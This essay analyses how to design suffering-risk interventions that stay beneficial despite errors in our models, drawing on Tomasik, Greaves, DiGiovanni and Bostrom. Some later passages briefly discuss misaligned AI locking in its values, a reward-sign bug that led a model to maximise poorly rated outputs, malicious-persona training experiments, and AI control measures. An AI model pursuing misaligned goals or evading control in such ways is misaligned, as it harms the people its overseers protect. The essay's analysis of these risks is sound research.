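# Robustness to errors in our understanding as a design criterion for suffering-risk interventions

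## Suffering risks and why their causes are hard to model

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. This definition comes from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. They worry mostly about futures in which humans, or machines that humans built, have settled space, so that sentient beings vastly outnumber those alive today. Anyone who wants to make such futures less bad has to act now, with an understanding of them that is coarse and probably wrong in places. In a 2023 survey, *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni accordingly described much of the field's research as a search for robust interventions. An intervention is a deliberate attempt to make some future outcome more or less likely. It is robust to the degree that the case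 for its doing more good than harm still holds when the understanding behind it contains mistakes.

Althaus and Gloor use "significant" to mean significant relative to the expected future suffering that people could do something about, so even a very good future can contain an s-risk. Their example is an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. They count this as an s-risk but not as an existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as an outcome that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

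Other writers define s-risks differently. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, requires the suffering to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude, which excludes factory farming. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes in its 2022 profile *'S-risks'* that people often reserve the term for outcomes worse than human extinction. Its staff guess that such outcomes are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction, though they think the future could well contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far. A probability estimate for s-risks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

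Baumann sorts s-risks by how they would come about. An incidental s-risk is a by-product of something an agent pursues for other reasons. For instance, a civilisation might run detailed simulations of evolving life to predict how other civilisations behave, and the simulated animals might be able to suffer. The people running the simulations could be indifferent to this, or prefer a painless version but be unwilling to spend the extra resources on it. In an agential s-risk, somebody intends the harm. A sadistic dictator with advanced technology and a permanent hold on power could cause one. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. An example would be wild animals suffering from hunger, disease and predation, as they do on Earth, but on a great many planets. (If humans carried the wildlife to those planets, Baumann would call the result incidental.) He finds natural s-risks the least worrying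 of the three, since nobody has observed life beyond Earth.

He also warns against taking the examples too seriously. They are informed guesses, and together they might make up only a small fraction of s-risks. The rest would be scenarios nobody has thought of.

### Expected value, size and sign

The usual way to compare actions with uncertain results is by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products.

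A hypothetical intervention has a 70% chance of preventing 100 units of suffering and a 30% chance of backfiring and adding 200 units. In expectation, it prevents 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 units of suffering.

Suppose the designers overestimated both amounts of suffering by a factor of ten. The true figure is then +1, so the intervention is a much worse use of money than they thought, but it still helps on average. If they got the amounts right but the probability of success is really 0.65, the figure is 65 − 70 = −5, and doing nothing would be better. This second mistake changes the sign of the expected effect, not just its size, so extra money and effort make things worse. In this example the sign flips when the probability of success drops below two thirds, so an error of five percentage points is enough.

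Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, proposed working out the sign of a change, meaning whether it would be good or bad, before asking how much influence anyone has over it. He found it very hard to tell whether more economic growth would be good or bad for the long-term future, even setting aside what it would take to achieve. He wanted "signposts", quantities that are easy to recognise in practice and whose sign we have strong reason to be sure of. A candidate can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. "Maximise expected value" has a certain sign but doesn't help anyone choose between actual projects, while the number of people in a lecture room is easy to count even if we have no idea whether more of them would be better for the world.

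### Why the causes resist modelling

The probabilities in the invented example were given, but for a real intervention they have to come from a causal model, which describes the steps by which the action is supposed to have its effect. For s-risks, there is little on which to base such a model.

Nothing on this scale has happened before. DiGiovanni's nearest precedent is the rise of factory farming. The meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and about 70 billion in 2020. This is some evidence for the incidental mechanism, because an efficient way to meet an ordinary demand produced enormous suffering that nobody especially wanted. But we can't infer from it how often civilisations go on to do the same across many planets. Baumann compares our position to that of medieval scholars, who could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb.

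The systems involved are also complex, and DiGiovanni thinks coarse models of human societies and artificial intelligence are probably the best anyone can do, with considerable uncertainty left over. Making a small improvement now and letting it compound over generations may not avoid this problem, because something unforeseen could stop the compounding or turn it in the wrong direction.

People usually correct bad models by seeing what happens. Bostrom points out that we can learn from the results of billions of people's attempts to live long and have healthy families and decent careers. Somebody trying to influence an interstellar civilisation gets no such feedback. Baumann concludes that conventional evidence-based methods therefore do not carry over straightforwardly. Unlike a charity that can count malaria cases before and after it hands out nets, a group working on s-risks could be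 doing harm for decades without any sign of it.

The study of suffering risks is also young. Althaus and Gloor credit Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term in a 2013 essay, and 80,000 Hours thought in 2022 that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on the problem. Because the field is so small and new, its researchers have had little opportunity to find one another's mistakes.

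Althaus and Gloor argue that s-risks can warrant concern even if the models are this poor. The claim that some s-risk will occur is a disjunction, which can be fairly probable even when each of its parts is not. For example, twenty independent scenarios with a probability of 1 per cent each would give about an 18 per cent chance of at least one. Nobody has measured the 1 per cent, however, and 80,000 Hours mentions that agents in general seem to strive for happiness and away from suffering, which is a reason to think the figure too high. If Althaus and Gloor are right, anyone who wants to intervene can have good grounds for concern about the whole class and still have very little confidence in the model of any one pathway. Baumann adds that a vivid scenario tends to seem more representative than it is, and he keeps his own examples short for that reason.

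### Cluelessness and lock-in

Even a good model of the next few decades would leave out most of an action's consequences. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a story from the priest Max Tremmel. Johann Kühberger told Tremmel that, as a boy, he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

Philosophers call the resulting problem cluelessness, which means being unable to say whether the total consequences of an action are better than those of its alternative. Hilary Greaves's paper *Cluelessness* (2016) separates a harmless form of it from a troubling one. Suppose someone helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and the differences persist for centuries. They don't reliably cancel out, because the sum of many independent positive and negative effects tends to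 move away from zero, and its typical magnitude grows with the square root of their number. But for any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. The two stories deserve equal probability, so together they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it should not trouble anyone who acts on expected value.

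Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons to expect systematic long-run benefits from an action, real reasons to expect systematic long-run harms, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is distributing bednets against malaria. Fairly solid data support the direct benefits. But saving children's lives also affects population size for generations, and there are serious arguments both for and against a larger population being good. This effect could be bigger than the direct benefit. Because the opposing considerations are not symmetric, there is no justification for assuming they cancel out.

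Interventions against s-risks are much more like the bednets than the old lady, since people undertake them for long-run reasons, and those reasons often point both ways. For the invented intervention from earlier, if the evidence only supports a probability of success between 0.55 and 0.8, the expected value lies between −35 and +40 and has no definite sign. Greaves explores the view that a rational person should then have imprecise credences, a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. She allows that a sceptic, who would just settle on a single number, may be right to reject this view. Settling on a number does restore a sign, but two people with the same evidence could choose 0.6 and 0.7 and reach opposite conclusions about whether to go ahead. A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and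 concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

DiGiovanni's main reply to the problem is to look for lock-in, where the world enters a state that then persists for a very long time. Suppose the world could soon enter either of two such states, one much more prone to s-risks than the other, and some action foreseeably makes the better one more likely. Evaluating that action then requires predicting events only until the world enters one of the states, because the state's persistence makes the effect last.

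The term "lock-in" is slightly misleading because it suggests that change is impossible. A regime may last simply because the people in charge never want to change it, even though they could. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, adopts a looser definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They consider a feature of the world locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities remain afterwards. The feature can keep changing in the meantime. A common objection is that history has been in constant flux, so effects fade over time. The essay responds that constant change can still end in a lasting state, just as a roulette wheel spins unpredictably before the ball settles in one slot.

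The analogy shows only that past flux doesn't rule out later stability. Lock-in shortens the forecast, but we would still have to do the hardest part and work out which of the two states contains more suffering over an immense period. DiGiovanni concedes that this might be very difficult, as might stopping a gradual drift into the worse state.

### Crucial considerations

Cluelessness concerns the evidence that people already have. They may also be missing what Bostrom calls a crucial consideration, a fact or argument that would overturn their conclusion. He compares discovering one to a hiker noticing that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so that the earlier careful adjustments to the route no longer matter, even though they were sensible.

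Sometimes these discoveries come in a series, each reversing the conclusion drawn from the one before. Bostrom's example is public funding for nanotechnology. One should support it because nanotechnology could bring better medicine and clean energy, until one considers that it could also yield new weapons of mass destruction. But if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will build it anyway, so perhaps one should support it after all. Then again, if the responsible people are already ahead, more money only shortens the time left to prepare. Bostrom continues for several more steps and says he has no reason to think he has reached the last one.

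The s-risk literature also contains reversals. Somebody worried about wild animals on distant planets might favour space settlement, because only a spacefaring civilisation could help them. DiGiovanni points out that the same civilisation would have astronomical resources with which to cause suffering, by accident or on purpose. An intervention against natural s-risks could therefore increase incidental and agential ones. Planners can take this reversal into account because it is known, but reversals that nobody has discovered are harder to plan for. Philosophers discuss these as part of the problem of unawareness.

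### Who works on s-risks

Two small organisations focus mainly on s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity registered in England and Wales, concentrates on s-risks that could arise from artificial intelligence. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which publishes Baumann's typology, studies both the ethical views that give weight to s-risks and practical ways to reduce them. These organisations and their readers mostly write essays, research agendas and posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and similar sites. Bostrom's piece is the transcript of a talk. Academic philosophers such as Greaves and Mogensen develop the theory of cluelessness in journal articles and working papers, using examples from global health.

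Nearly all of the claims in this literature therefore rest on argument rather than measurement. Nobody has observed an intervention reducing an s-risk, so an author who calls one promising is making a judgement about plausibility. Authors also differ in these judgements. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (Ajantaival, 2025), a paper from the Center for Reducing Suffering, lists the intermediate goals with the most support in the field, including cooperation and safeguards against malevolent leaders, but reports no clear consensus on which are best.

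The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes experiments on how training can give language models malicious personas. The Center was still running this research in 2026, alongside conceptual work on bargaining methods that might keep conflicts between AI systems from becoming catastrophic. The experiments provide data on how present-day models respond to training, but linking those results to suffering on a cosmic scale takes several further steps, which again rest on argument. The Center also develops frameworks for deciding when and how to intervene robustly, but much of that research remains unpublished, so outsiders can examine only a public memo and a few posts.

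## The argument for designing against errors in our models

DiGiovanni makes the case for robust interventions in a few sentences. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. An effective intervention has to prevent some precondition for s-risks, and the change it makes has to be both contingent and persistent.
2. Human societies and AI are so complex that people can form only coarse models of them.
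3. Those models will contain errors.
4. Because of the errors, naive interventions could backfire. They could increase the harm they target, or cause a greater harm elsewhere.
5. Researchers should therefore look for interventions that do more good than harm even if the models are wrong.

DiGiovanni takes the two conditions in the opening premise from the philosopher William MacAskill. An outcome is contingent if near-term events can affect it, and persistent if it doesn't easily change later. For example, a campaign to ban simulations of suffering animals would change nothing if every advanced civilisation ended up running them regardless, and very little if it won a ban that the next government repealed.

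An intervention can meet both conditions and still do harm, for instance by steering the world into a worse state that then lasts. So choosing interventions for their lasting effects also makes any mistakes last. A government can repeal a bad road-safety law after seeing the accident figures, but people who have helped to lock in the wrong values or institutions may be unable to correct their mistake.

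A coarse model can be right, so coarseness alone doesn't show that a model is mistaken. "It will rain tomorrow" leaves out nearly everything about the weather and is often true. Errors are so likely in our models of s-risks because s-risks are complex, we lack precedents and feedback, and the field is new.

Errors in a model don't always make an intervention backfire. The dangerous errors are those that change the sign of the intervention's impact, and an easy way to make one is to leave out an effect that works in the opposite direction. Suppose advocates reduce the demand for beef by telling people how intelligent cows are. If their audience switches to chicken, more animals suffer, since it takes many chickens to replace the meat from one cow. The advocates may have been entirely right about how people would respond to the message about cows, but their intervention was naive because they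 acted as if their model had no gaps.

Accepting the conclusion can mean redesigning an intervention instead of dropping it. Space settlement could relieve or increase suffering on other planets, so DiGiovanni prefers to make future people more willing to help wild animals there *if* they are settling space anyway. Someone can support this without knowing whether settlement is good or bad overall, so an error on that question matters much less. But even if the goal is right, pursuing it could have unintended effects. The settlers might try to help and make things worse, or their new concern for the animals might become a motive for settling.

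The argument gives researchers a reason to look for robust interventions. It doesn't show that there are any.

### Seat belts and changing verdicts

The argument depends largely on how easily an omission from our models can change the sign of an intervention's estimated value. In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, Tomasik (2013) illustrates this with an imaginary conversation between his 2005 and 2013 selves.

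In 2005, a friend told him that nobody can assess all the effects of an action. He answered that the unknown effects could equally be good or bad, so they cancel out, and gave the example of building safer seat belts, which is good because seat belts prevent injuries.

The older Tomasik points out that seat belts also keep more people alive to eat meat. A person eats over a thousand chickens in a lifetime and roughly ten times as many fish, so perhaps seat belts are bad. The younger one accepts this and assumes that everything else cancels out. But safer cars also encourage driving, which leads to more car parks on land where wild animals would otherwise have lived short lives and died painfully, so seat belts look good again. More driving also means more greenhouse gases, and climate change could destabilise politics and make compromise harder in the far future, where the stakes are much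 larger, so seat belts look bad again. Then again, people who see fewer early deaths may feel less threatened and plan further ahead. Tomasik stops shortly after this.

He chose considerations that alternate and didn't estimate how large most of the effects would be, so we can't infer from the dialogue how often real verdicts would flip. Some of its steps also rest on contested moral views. A reader who doesn't think it better for a suffering wild animal never to have lived won't count the car parks as a benefit. The example does show that a model can be accurate about the effects it includes and still give the wrong sign, since nobody in the dialogue disputes that seat belts prevent injuries. Seat belts are also an easy case, because engineers and statisticians can measure their main effect, which they can't do for an s-risk intervention.

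The verdict can keep changing even when we use a single measure instead of comparing things as different as injuries, fish and politics. Another of Tomasik's examples uses the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, with which health economists count years of life weighted by their quality. If the Pope relaxed the Catholic Church's prohibition on birth control, fewer people in Africa would catch HIV, which would add QALYs, but fewer people would be born, which would reduce them. Including farm animals, whose lives may be bad enough to have negative QALYs, favours birth control again, while including the wild animals that a larger human population would displace counts against it. Better access to birth control might also give women more power and make society more stable, which could improve the lives of an enormous number of future people.

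### Estimating what is still missing

Tomasik also asks whether people could predict the considerations they haven't discovered from the ones they have. He imagines a boy called Andrew who sees people giving blood and forms a view on whether he would like to donate too. Each time Andrew learns something new, he gives it a number, positive if it favours donating and negative if it counts against it.

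| What Andrew notices or learns | Value | Running total | Does he favour donating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors get stuck with needles | −1 | −1 | No |
| Donated blood saves lives | +3 | +2 | Yes |
| The people it saves go on to damage the environment | −5 | −3 | No |
| Human activities such as driving and farming kill wild animals | −2 | −5 | No |
| Wild animals suffer immensely anyway, and humans reduce their numbers | +10 | +5 | Yes |
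| Donating takes time | −1 | +4 | Yes |

After his first impression, Andrew makes five discoveries, three of which reverse his decision. Their mean value is 1. Their squared distances from the mean are 4, 36, 9, 81 and 4, which total 134. Dividing by four (one less than the number of discoveries) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 5.8. Dividing that by the square root of five gives a standard error of about 2.6, which measures how far the sample's average is likely to be from the true average. With an error this large, an average of 1 is compatible with future considerations mostly favouring donation or mostly opposing it.

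A hundred discoveries with the same spread would reduce the standard error to about 0.6, and Tomasik concludes that people can be more confident the more considerations they have examined. But this confidence is about the average. If the considerations follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5.8, the next one has only about a 57 per cent chance of being positive and roughly a one in five chance of being below −4, which would be enough to stop Andrew donating.

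Tomasik has several doubts about the method himself. Nobody knows how many considerations remain, or whether they all come from the same distribution. Later ones might tend to be larger, because a later discovery can overturn many earlier ones at once. The way Andrew divides up his discoveries also affects the result. If he split the +10 for wild animals into +2 for vertebrates and +8 for invertebrates, the mean would stay positive but the standard error would fall from 2.6 to about 1.9, even though he had learned nothing new.

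Magnus Vinding, who writes on suffering-focused ethics, raised the deeper problem that our whole value system and worldview could still change, and that undiscovered considerations probably depend on one another in complicated ways. Tomasik prints this objection without answering it. Andrew, for example, put −5 on the environmental damage because he had come to value nature very highly. Finding out how much wild animals suffer gives him a reason to value untouched nature less, so he should revise the −5 as well as add the +10. The standard error is also unreliable if his discoveries aren't independent. If the same group of friends led him to both environmentalism and animal ethics, he has fewer than five separate pieces of evidence.

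The method looks more promising when nearly all the known considerations agree. In Tomasik's example, almost everything anyone can think of counts against starting fights with random people on the street, which suggests to him that most undiscovered considerations would too. Buhler (2025), in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, replies that the considerations people happen to think of are unlikely to be a representative sample. Someone who already finds street fights repugnant may notice more reasons against them, while tribal instincts might push the other way, and we don't know how to weigh these biases. Buhler isn't defending street fights, but he thinks the common-sense objection to them is unrelated to their consequences until the end of time, so it isn't evidence about those consequences.

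His objection seems right for effects in the distant future, where nobody has checked whether the known considerations resemble the unknown ones. For s-risk interventions, the known considerations often conflict anyway, as they do in Andrew's case, and then even a perfectly representative sample of this size would help little.

### The objection that unknown effects cancel out

If people can't estimate the missing considerations, perhaps they may as well ignore them, as Tomasik did in 2005. The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Dale Dorsey, whom Mogensen cites, have argued that the unforeseeable effects of any two actions are very likely to cancel out. Greaves's point about sums of independent effects makes it improbable that they will actually do so.

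A more careful objector would say that the unknown effects cancel out *in expectation*. This relies on the principle of indifference, according to which a rational person gives two possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours either. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Greaves gives the example of drawing a book from a shelf where each cover has a single colour. We have no evidence about whether the book will be red, which suggests a probability of one half. But if there are ten possible colours, we also have no evidence about which it will be, which suggests that the probability of red is one tenth.

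Greaves accepts indifference in some cases, since statisticians rely on something like it when they interpret medical trials. But she thinks no plausible version covers complex cluelessness, which is the usual situation for s-risk interventions.

Tomasik replies to his younger self that the verdict depends on which considerations someone has noticed so far. At the start of the dialogue, the younger Tomasik assumed that everything except injuries cancelled out, including meat consumption. When he noticed meat consumption, he counted it separately and assumed that the rest cancelled out. Under the same rule, someone who stops after two considerations will reach the opposite verdict from someone who stops after three.

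A defender could say that this is just how learning works. The expected winnings from an even bet on a coin are zero before it lands and nonzero afterwards, but it wasn't irrational to call them zero beforehand. I think this reply is fair but limited.

 

The reversals show that verdicts reached in this way are fragile, which is a weaker charge than irrationality.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that the standard expected-value framework suits such decisions badly because people can't conceive of many of the relevant futures. Elsewhere in the same series of essays, he answers the claim of symmetry by considering the effect of a new discovery. Suppose you are deciding whether to campaign for digital minds, and you assume that the considerations you haven't thought of favour campaigning and not campaigning equally. Then you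 discover a new way the campaign could do harm. You should now reconsider what else you might be missing. One hidden problem may be a sign of others, which is a reason for pessimism, but there is also one fewer left to find. These two reasons are very unlikely to be exactly equal in strength, so the assumption of symmetry fails.

DiGiovanni concludes that the balance of the unknown considerations is indeterminate. Someone who prefers precise probabilities can reject this and assign the balance a number, but that number will hardly ever be exactly zero, so they would have to estimate the unknown effects rather than leave them out.

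Even if we could show that the factors a model omits cancel out, this would not correct mistakes in what the model includes, such as an overestimated probability of success.

### The objection that robustness is only risk aversion

A risk-averse person gives up some expected value to reduce the chance of a bad result. This can make sense with one's own savings, but an altruist who turns down a gamble with higher expected value to avoid being responsible for harm is arguably putting a clear conscience before the people who need help. Tomasik anticipates the objection that favoring robust interventions is this kind of risk aversion. He replies that on many concrete issues an action is about as likely to do harm as good, so robust interventions are our best hope of achieving an expected value that isn't close to zero.

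For example, a bold project might have a 50% chance of preventing 100 units of suffering and a 50% chance of adding 98, so its expected benefit is 1 unit prevented. A modest project with an 80% chance of preventing 10 units and a 20% chance of adding 5 has an expected benefit of 7, so even somebody who doesn't mind risk at all should choose the modest one.

The reply fails if the bold project is slightly better than it looks. Once its chance of success exceeds about 53%, it has the higher expected value, and anyone who still chooses the modest project for its safety is being risk-averse. Coarse models aren't precise enough to reliably separate 50% from 53%. Tomasik accepts that the choice ultimately depends on expected value, and that a decent guess about which specific problem will matter could give people a lot of leverage. He also describes a 2013 talk in which Nick Beckstead said that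 broad approaches look more robustly good but that some targeted ones may bring outsized returns.

Safe interventions can also achieve very little. Tomasik points out that playing chess with people in an old people's home is almost certain to do some good but doesn't maximise expected value. If the aim were only to avoid doing harm compared with inaction, the best policy would be to do nothing. He favours broad improvements such as greater cooperation and wisdom because he expects them to have a reasonable chance of making a reasonably large difference, partly by leaving hard questions to better-informed successors. If that expectation depends on the same poor models as everything else, broad improvements may also have an expected value close to zero.

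This reply is also in tension with Tomasik's case against cancelling out. Equal chances of harm and benefit give an expected value near zero only if the harms and benefits are of similar size, and he has given no reason to think they are. It would be more consistent to say that the expected value of a speculative project is unknown.

That makes the objection harder to answer. Mogensen discusses the maximality rule, on which people with imprecise credences should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability distribution in their set. He finds the rule plausible, though he doesn't claim that it is the only correct one. The previous section described an intervention whose expected value lay anywhere between −35 and +40. It is better than a robust intervention worth +5 on some distributions and worse on others, so the rule permits either. Choosing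 the robust intervention because its value is definite would then express a dislike of ambiguity, which is close to what the critic alleged.

Robustness does affect whether doing nothing is permissible. If only the uncertain intervention is available, the maximality rule permits doing nothing as well as intervening, because the intervention has negative value under some distributions. If the robust intervention is also available, the rule no longer permits doing nothing, because doing nothing is worse than the robust intervention under every distribution.

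## What makes an intervention robust

Some interventions come closer than others to beating doing nothing under every plausible set of beliefs, whether or not any real intervention fully does so. In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni calls an intervention robust to the extent that the argument that it is net positive is not sensitive to unusually hard-to-estimate factors. He mainly has in mind undiscovered crucial considerations about how the intervention could backfire.

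On this definition, an intervention's robustness depends on the argument for it, not on its outcome. If a charity builds a clinic and an earthquake destroys it, the case for building it may still have been robust, because geologists can estimate the risk and the charity could have allowed for it. Nor does a good outcome make a reckless project robust. The word "unusually" matters because every plan depends on something uncertain. Next year's donations are uncertain in an ordinary way, but it is much harder to estimate what an interstellar civilisation would do with the resources of a galaxy. An argument that depends on a particular answer to that question is fragile.

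### Choosing a target and hitting it

People who design an intervention usually pick something they hope to influence, the target variable, and believe that changing it in a certain direction would make the future better. They also believe that their project would change it in that direction. DiGiovanni credits Anni Leskelä with a framework that separates these two beliefs:

- **Outcome robustness:** moving the target variable in the chosen direction would be net positive.
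- **Implementation robustness:** the intervention would (i) move the target variable in that direction and (ii) avoid changing other variables in ways that might outweigh the benefit.

Condition (ii) allows for side effects. As DiGiovanni notes, an intervention meets it if we have good reason to think that its side effects are beneficial overall, or that the intended benefit outweighs them.

His diagram of the framework has four cases. In the favourable case, people know how the value of the future varies with the target, and they can change the target without changing anything else. For example, advocates might campaign for future civilisations to give moral consideration to more kinds of beings, known in the literature as moral circle expansion. In the favourable case, their campaign works, the concern lasts, later generations refuse to run painful simulations, and nothing else of importance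 changes.

Even a successful campaign to increase concern for animals or digital minds could cause more suffering. People who value such lives for their own sake may want to create a great many of them, and DiGiovanni points out that some of those lives could be miserable.

An intervention can also make the problem it targets worse. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (Buhler, 2025) discusses attempts to reduce the power of sadism, defined as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, including suffering that the sadist thinks somebody deserves. Most such attempts, and even research on the subject, may draw attention to sadism and spread the ideas that encourage it. Buhler thinks it very unlikely by default that any agent would sadistically cause suffering on an astronomical scale, so it isn't obvious that worrying about the possibility makes it less likely. But attention might also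 persuade people that sadism is horrible and help those with sadistic tendencies overcome them, and Buhler doesn't claim that it does more harm than good. He suggests looking for historical data on whether sadism and similar traits became more or less common as they became better known.

In the remaining case, the target moves as intended but side effects outweigh the benefit. AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Someone worried about s-risks might support it because an uncontrolled AI could run vast numbers of suffering simulations as a means to its ends. But DiGiovanni describes how alignment research could also make a "near miss" more likely, in which training almost succeeds in making an AI reduce suffering, but a small error makes it increase suffering instead. An AI whose training fails badly will probably be indifferent to suffering,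 because most possible goals have nothing to do with it. A similar error happened on a small scale at OpenAI, when a bug made a language model maximise outputs that people rated poorly instead of avoiding them. Alignment research could also give malevolent people control over powerful AI. DiGiovanni concludes that it is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks.

DiGiovanni warns that people may call an intervention robust after checking only part of what robustness requires. They may see that its target is good but not ask whether they can hit it, or see that they can hit it but not ask what else they would change. The first mistake is easy to make with sadism, because almost everyone already agrees that less of it would be better.

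### Where the target ends and the side effects begin

It isn't always clear whether an intervention has a bad target or a bad side effect. Buhler, for example, considers what might happen if someone reduced the power of sadism. In some agents, sadism may go together with traits that make them less likely to keep control over the long-term future, so reducing it could leave more agents with lasting control and more potential for conflict between them.

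Buhler treats this as a problem with outcome robustness, but whether it is one depends on why the traits go together. If sadism itself makes agents lose control, perhaps by driving away their allies, the harm comes from reducing sadism, and every method of doing so will have the same drawback. If some way of training AI systems produces both sadism and the other traits, and the intervention replaces that training, the harm is a side effect of the method, and another method might avoid it.

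Choosing a different target can also make one half of the test easy, but it tends to make the other half harder. For someone who cares only about suffering, reducing the total amount of future suffering is good by definition, but nobody can tell whether a given project would do it. The proposal to promote help for wild animals only if people are settling space anyway is a milder change of target, which improves outcome robustness but still requires its designers to check for side effects. Bostrom's signposts have to pass much the same two-part test.

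### A calculation with three futures

We may not know whether an intervention is good or bad overall, even when its target is well chosen and we know how it changes the probabilities of different outcomes. DiGiovanni's work on unawareness represents the long-term future as a few states that the world could become locked into. The following example is a much simpler version with illustrative numbers.

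Suppose there are three possible futures, a good one with value B, a middling one with value R and a bad one with value M. An intervention moves ten percentage points of probability from the middling future to the good one. It also moves one percentage point from the middling future to the bad one. The change in expected value is

0.10 × (B − R) + 0.01 × (M − R).

We can set R to 0 and measure the other values relative to it. Suppose the evidence only narrows B to between 1 and 10 and M to between −50 and −1.

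- In the best case, the change is 0.10 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1) = +0.99.
- In the worst case, it is 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × (−50) = −0.40.

The intervention adds ten times as much probability to the good future as to the bad one, and everyone agrees on which future is which. It is unclear whether the intervention is good or bad on balance only because nobody knows precisely enough how good the one future would be and how bad the other would be.

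It does harm in expectation if the gap between the bad future and the middling one is more than ten times the gap between the middling one and the good one. When B is 1, this happens whenever M is below −10, but when B is more than 5, it can't happen anywhere in the assumed range. A researcher who showed that B is more than 5 would therefore know the sign of the expected effect without learning anything new about M.

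Ratios above ten are plausible for people who prioritise s-risks. DiGiovanni explains that the usual case for focusing on the worst outcomes assumes that turning a worst-case future into a median one would prevent many times more suffering than turning a median future into one with no suffering. Anyone who accepts this has a strong reason to check interventions for side effects that make the worst futures even slightly more likely.

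Working directly on the bad future doesn't guarantee a net benefit either. Suppose an intervention moves one percentage point of probability from the bad future to the middling one but, as a side effect, moves another from the good future to the middling one. The benefit lies between 0.01 and 0.50 and the harm between 0.01 and 0.10, so the total could be anywhere from −0.09 to +0.49, which is a more favourable range but still includes zero.

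### How each failure can reverse the sign

DiGiovanni works through a larger example for AI control, which means measures that limit the damage AI systems could do even if their goals are misaligned. He considers four futures: misaligned AI systems lock in their values, relatively benevolent humans lock in theirs, relatively malevolent humans lock in theirs, or something else happens. He values these futures as a typical longtermist would, not by suffering alone, and says he made the numbers up.

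For each kind of failure, he compares two sets of estimates that both fall within the ranges he considers reasonable:

| Kind of failure | What differs between the two sets of estimates | Change in expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Bad target | The benevolent-human future is worth 2.0 or only 0.2, while the misaligned-AI future is worth 0.7 | +0.0058 or −0.0122 |
| Target moves the wrong way | The misaligned-AI future becomes 0.5 percentage points less likely or 0.5 points more likely | +0.0005 or −0.0045 |
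| Side effects | The benevolent-human future gains 0.2 percentage points, or it gains 0.04 and "everything else" gains 0.16 | +0.0010 or −0.0003 |

He doubts the target because "humans settle space" and "misaligned AI systems settle space" are very coarse descriptions. Each covers many possible futures, and the differences among them could favour either side. As for implementation, AI companies might become complacent once they have safety measures, which could make an AI takeover more likely. The work could also increase other extinction risks, such as a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction.

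Someone who is sure that benevolent humans would do better than misaligned AI systems can reject the estimates behind the first reversal. That certainty doesn't help with the other two reversals, because the benevolent-human future is already better in both.

In the wrong-way case, the loss comes from the "everything else" future, which is worth 0.5 and becomes a further percentage point less likely. Making the misaligned-AI future more likely causes no loss in itself, because that future is worth exactly 0 in both sets of estimates. But probability added to one future has to come from another, so when an intervention makes the wrong future more likely, the harm depends partly on which future becomes less likely.

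DiGiovanni shows that an intervention can also lose its robustness by preventing somebody else from carrying out a project of uncertain sign. Suppose an intervention worth +5 persuades a donor to abandon a project worth somewhere between −35 and +40. The total effect is −35 if the project would have been worth +40, and +40 if it would have been worth −35. The intervention is robust when considered alone, but its total effect could be positive or negative.

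### Other meanings of robustness

Robustness to mistakes about causes is different from moral robustness, which means being good according to a wide range of plausible moral views. DiGiovanni discusses moral robustness as a possible reason to prioritise s-risks. People unsure which moral view is right may do best to choose something that is good according to many views, even if it isn't their own first choice. Severe suffering is worth preventing according to most moral views, but these views differ on what makes a future positively good. This arguably favours improving the quality of future lives over increasing their number.

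Moral uncertainty can also support other priorities. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that it favours preventing human extinction, because survivors would have time to work out what matters and act on it. DiGiovanni counters that in many futures with s-risks, typical human values no longer guide what happens either. For example, if people settle distant parts of space before they have reflected enough, the distances could make it very hard to coordinate on any moral priority. Keeping options open would then be a reason to prevent s-risks as well as extinction.

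An intervention may fail to achieve its goal even if people with many different moral views support that goal. For example, such people might all favour research on sadism, but if the research spread sadism, they would all consider the result harmful. Conversely, we might know that a policy would make the future population smaller, while people with different moral views disagreed about whether that was good.

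The two kinds of robustness are still connected, because outcome robustness depends on how we value the possible futures. In the three-futures example, somebody who cares only about suffering might value the good and middling futures equally if neither contains much suffering. For that person B equals R, so the ten-point shift has no value and the one-point shift to the bad future makes the intervention harmful under every estimate. Another person might agree completely about what the intervention would do, but care a great deal about the happiness in the good future, place B above 5, and consider the intervention clearly beneficial.

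Robustness also differs from low variance, which means that the possible results lie close together. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of preventing 10,000 units of suffering and otherwise does nothing. It will almost certainly fail, but if the odds are well established, its expected benefit of 100 units is robust. A second project will either prevent or cause one unit of suffering, depending on something nobody can estimate, so it has low variance but isn't robust.

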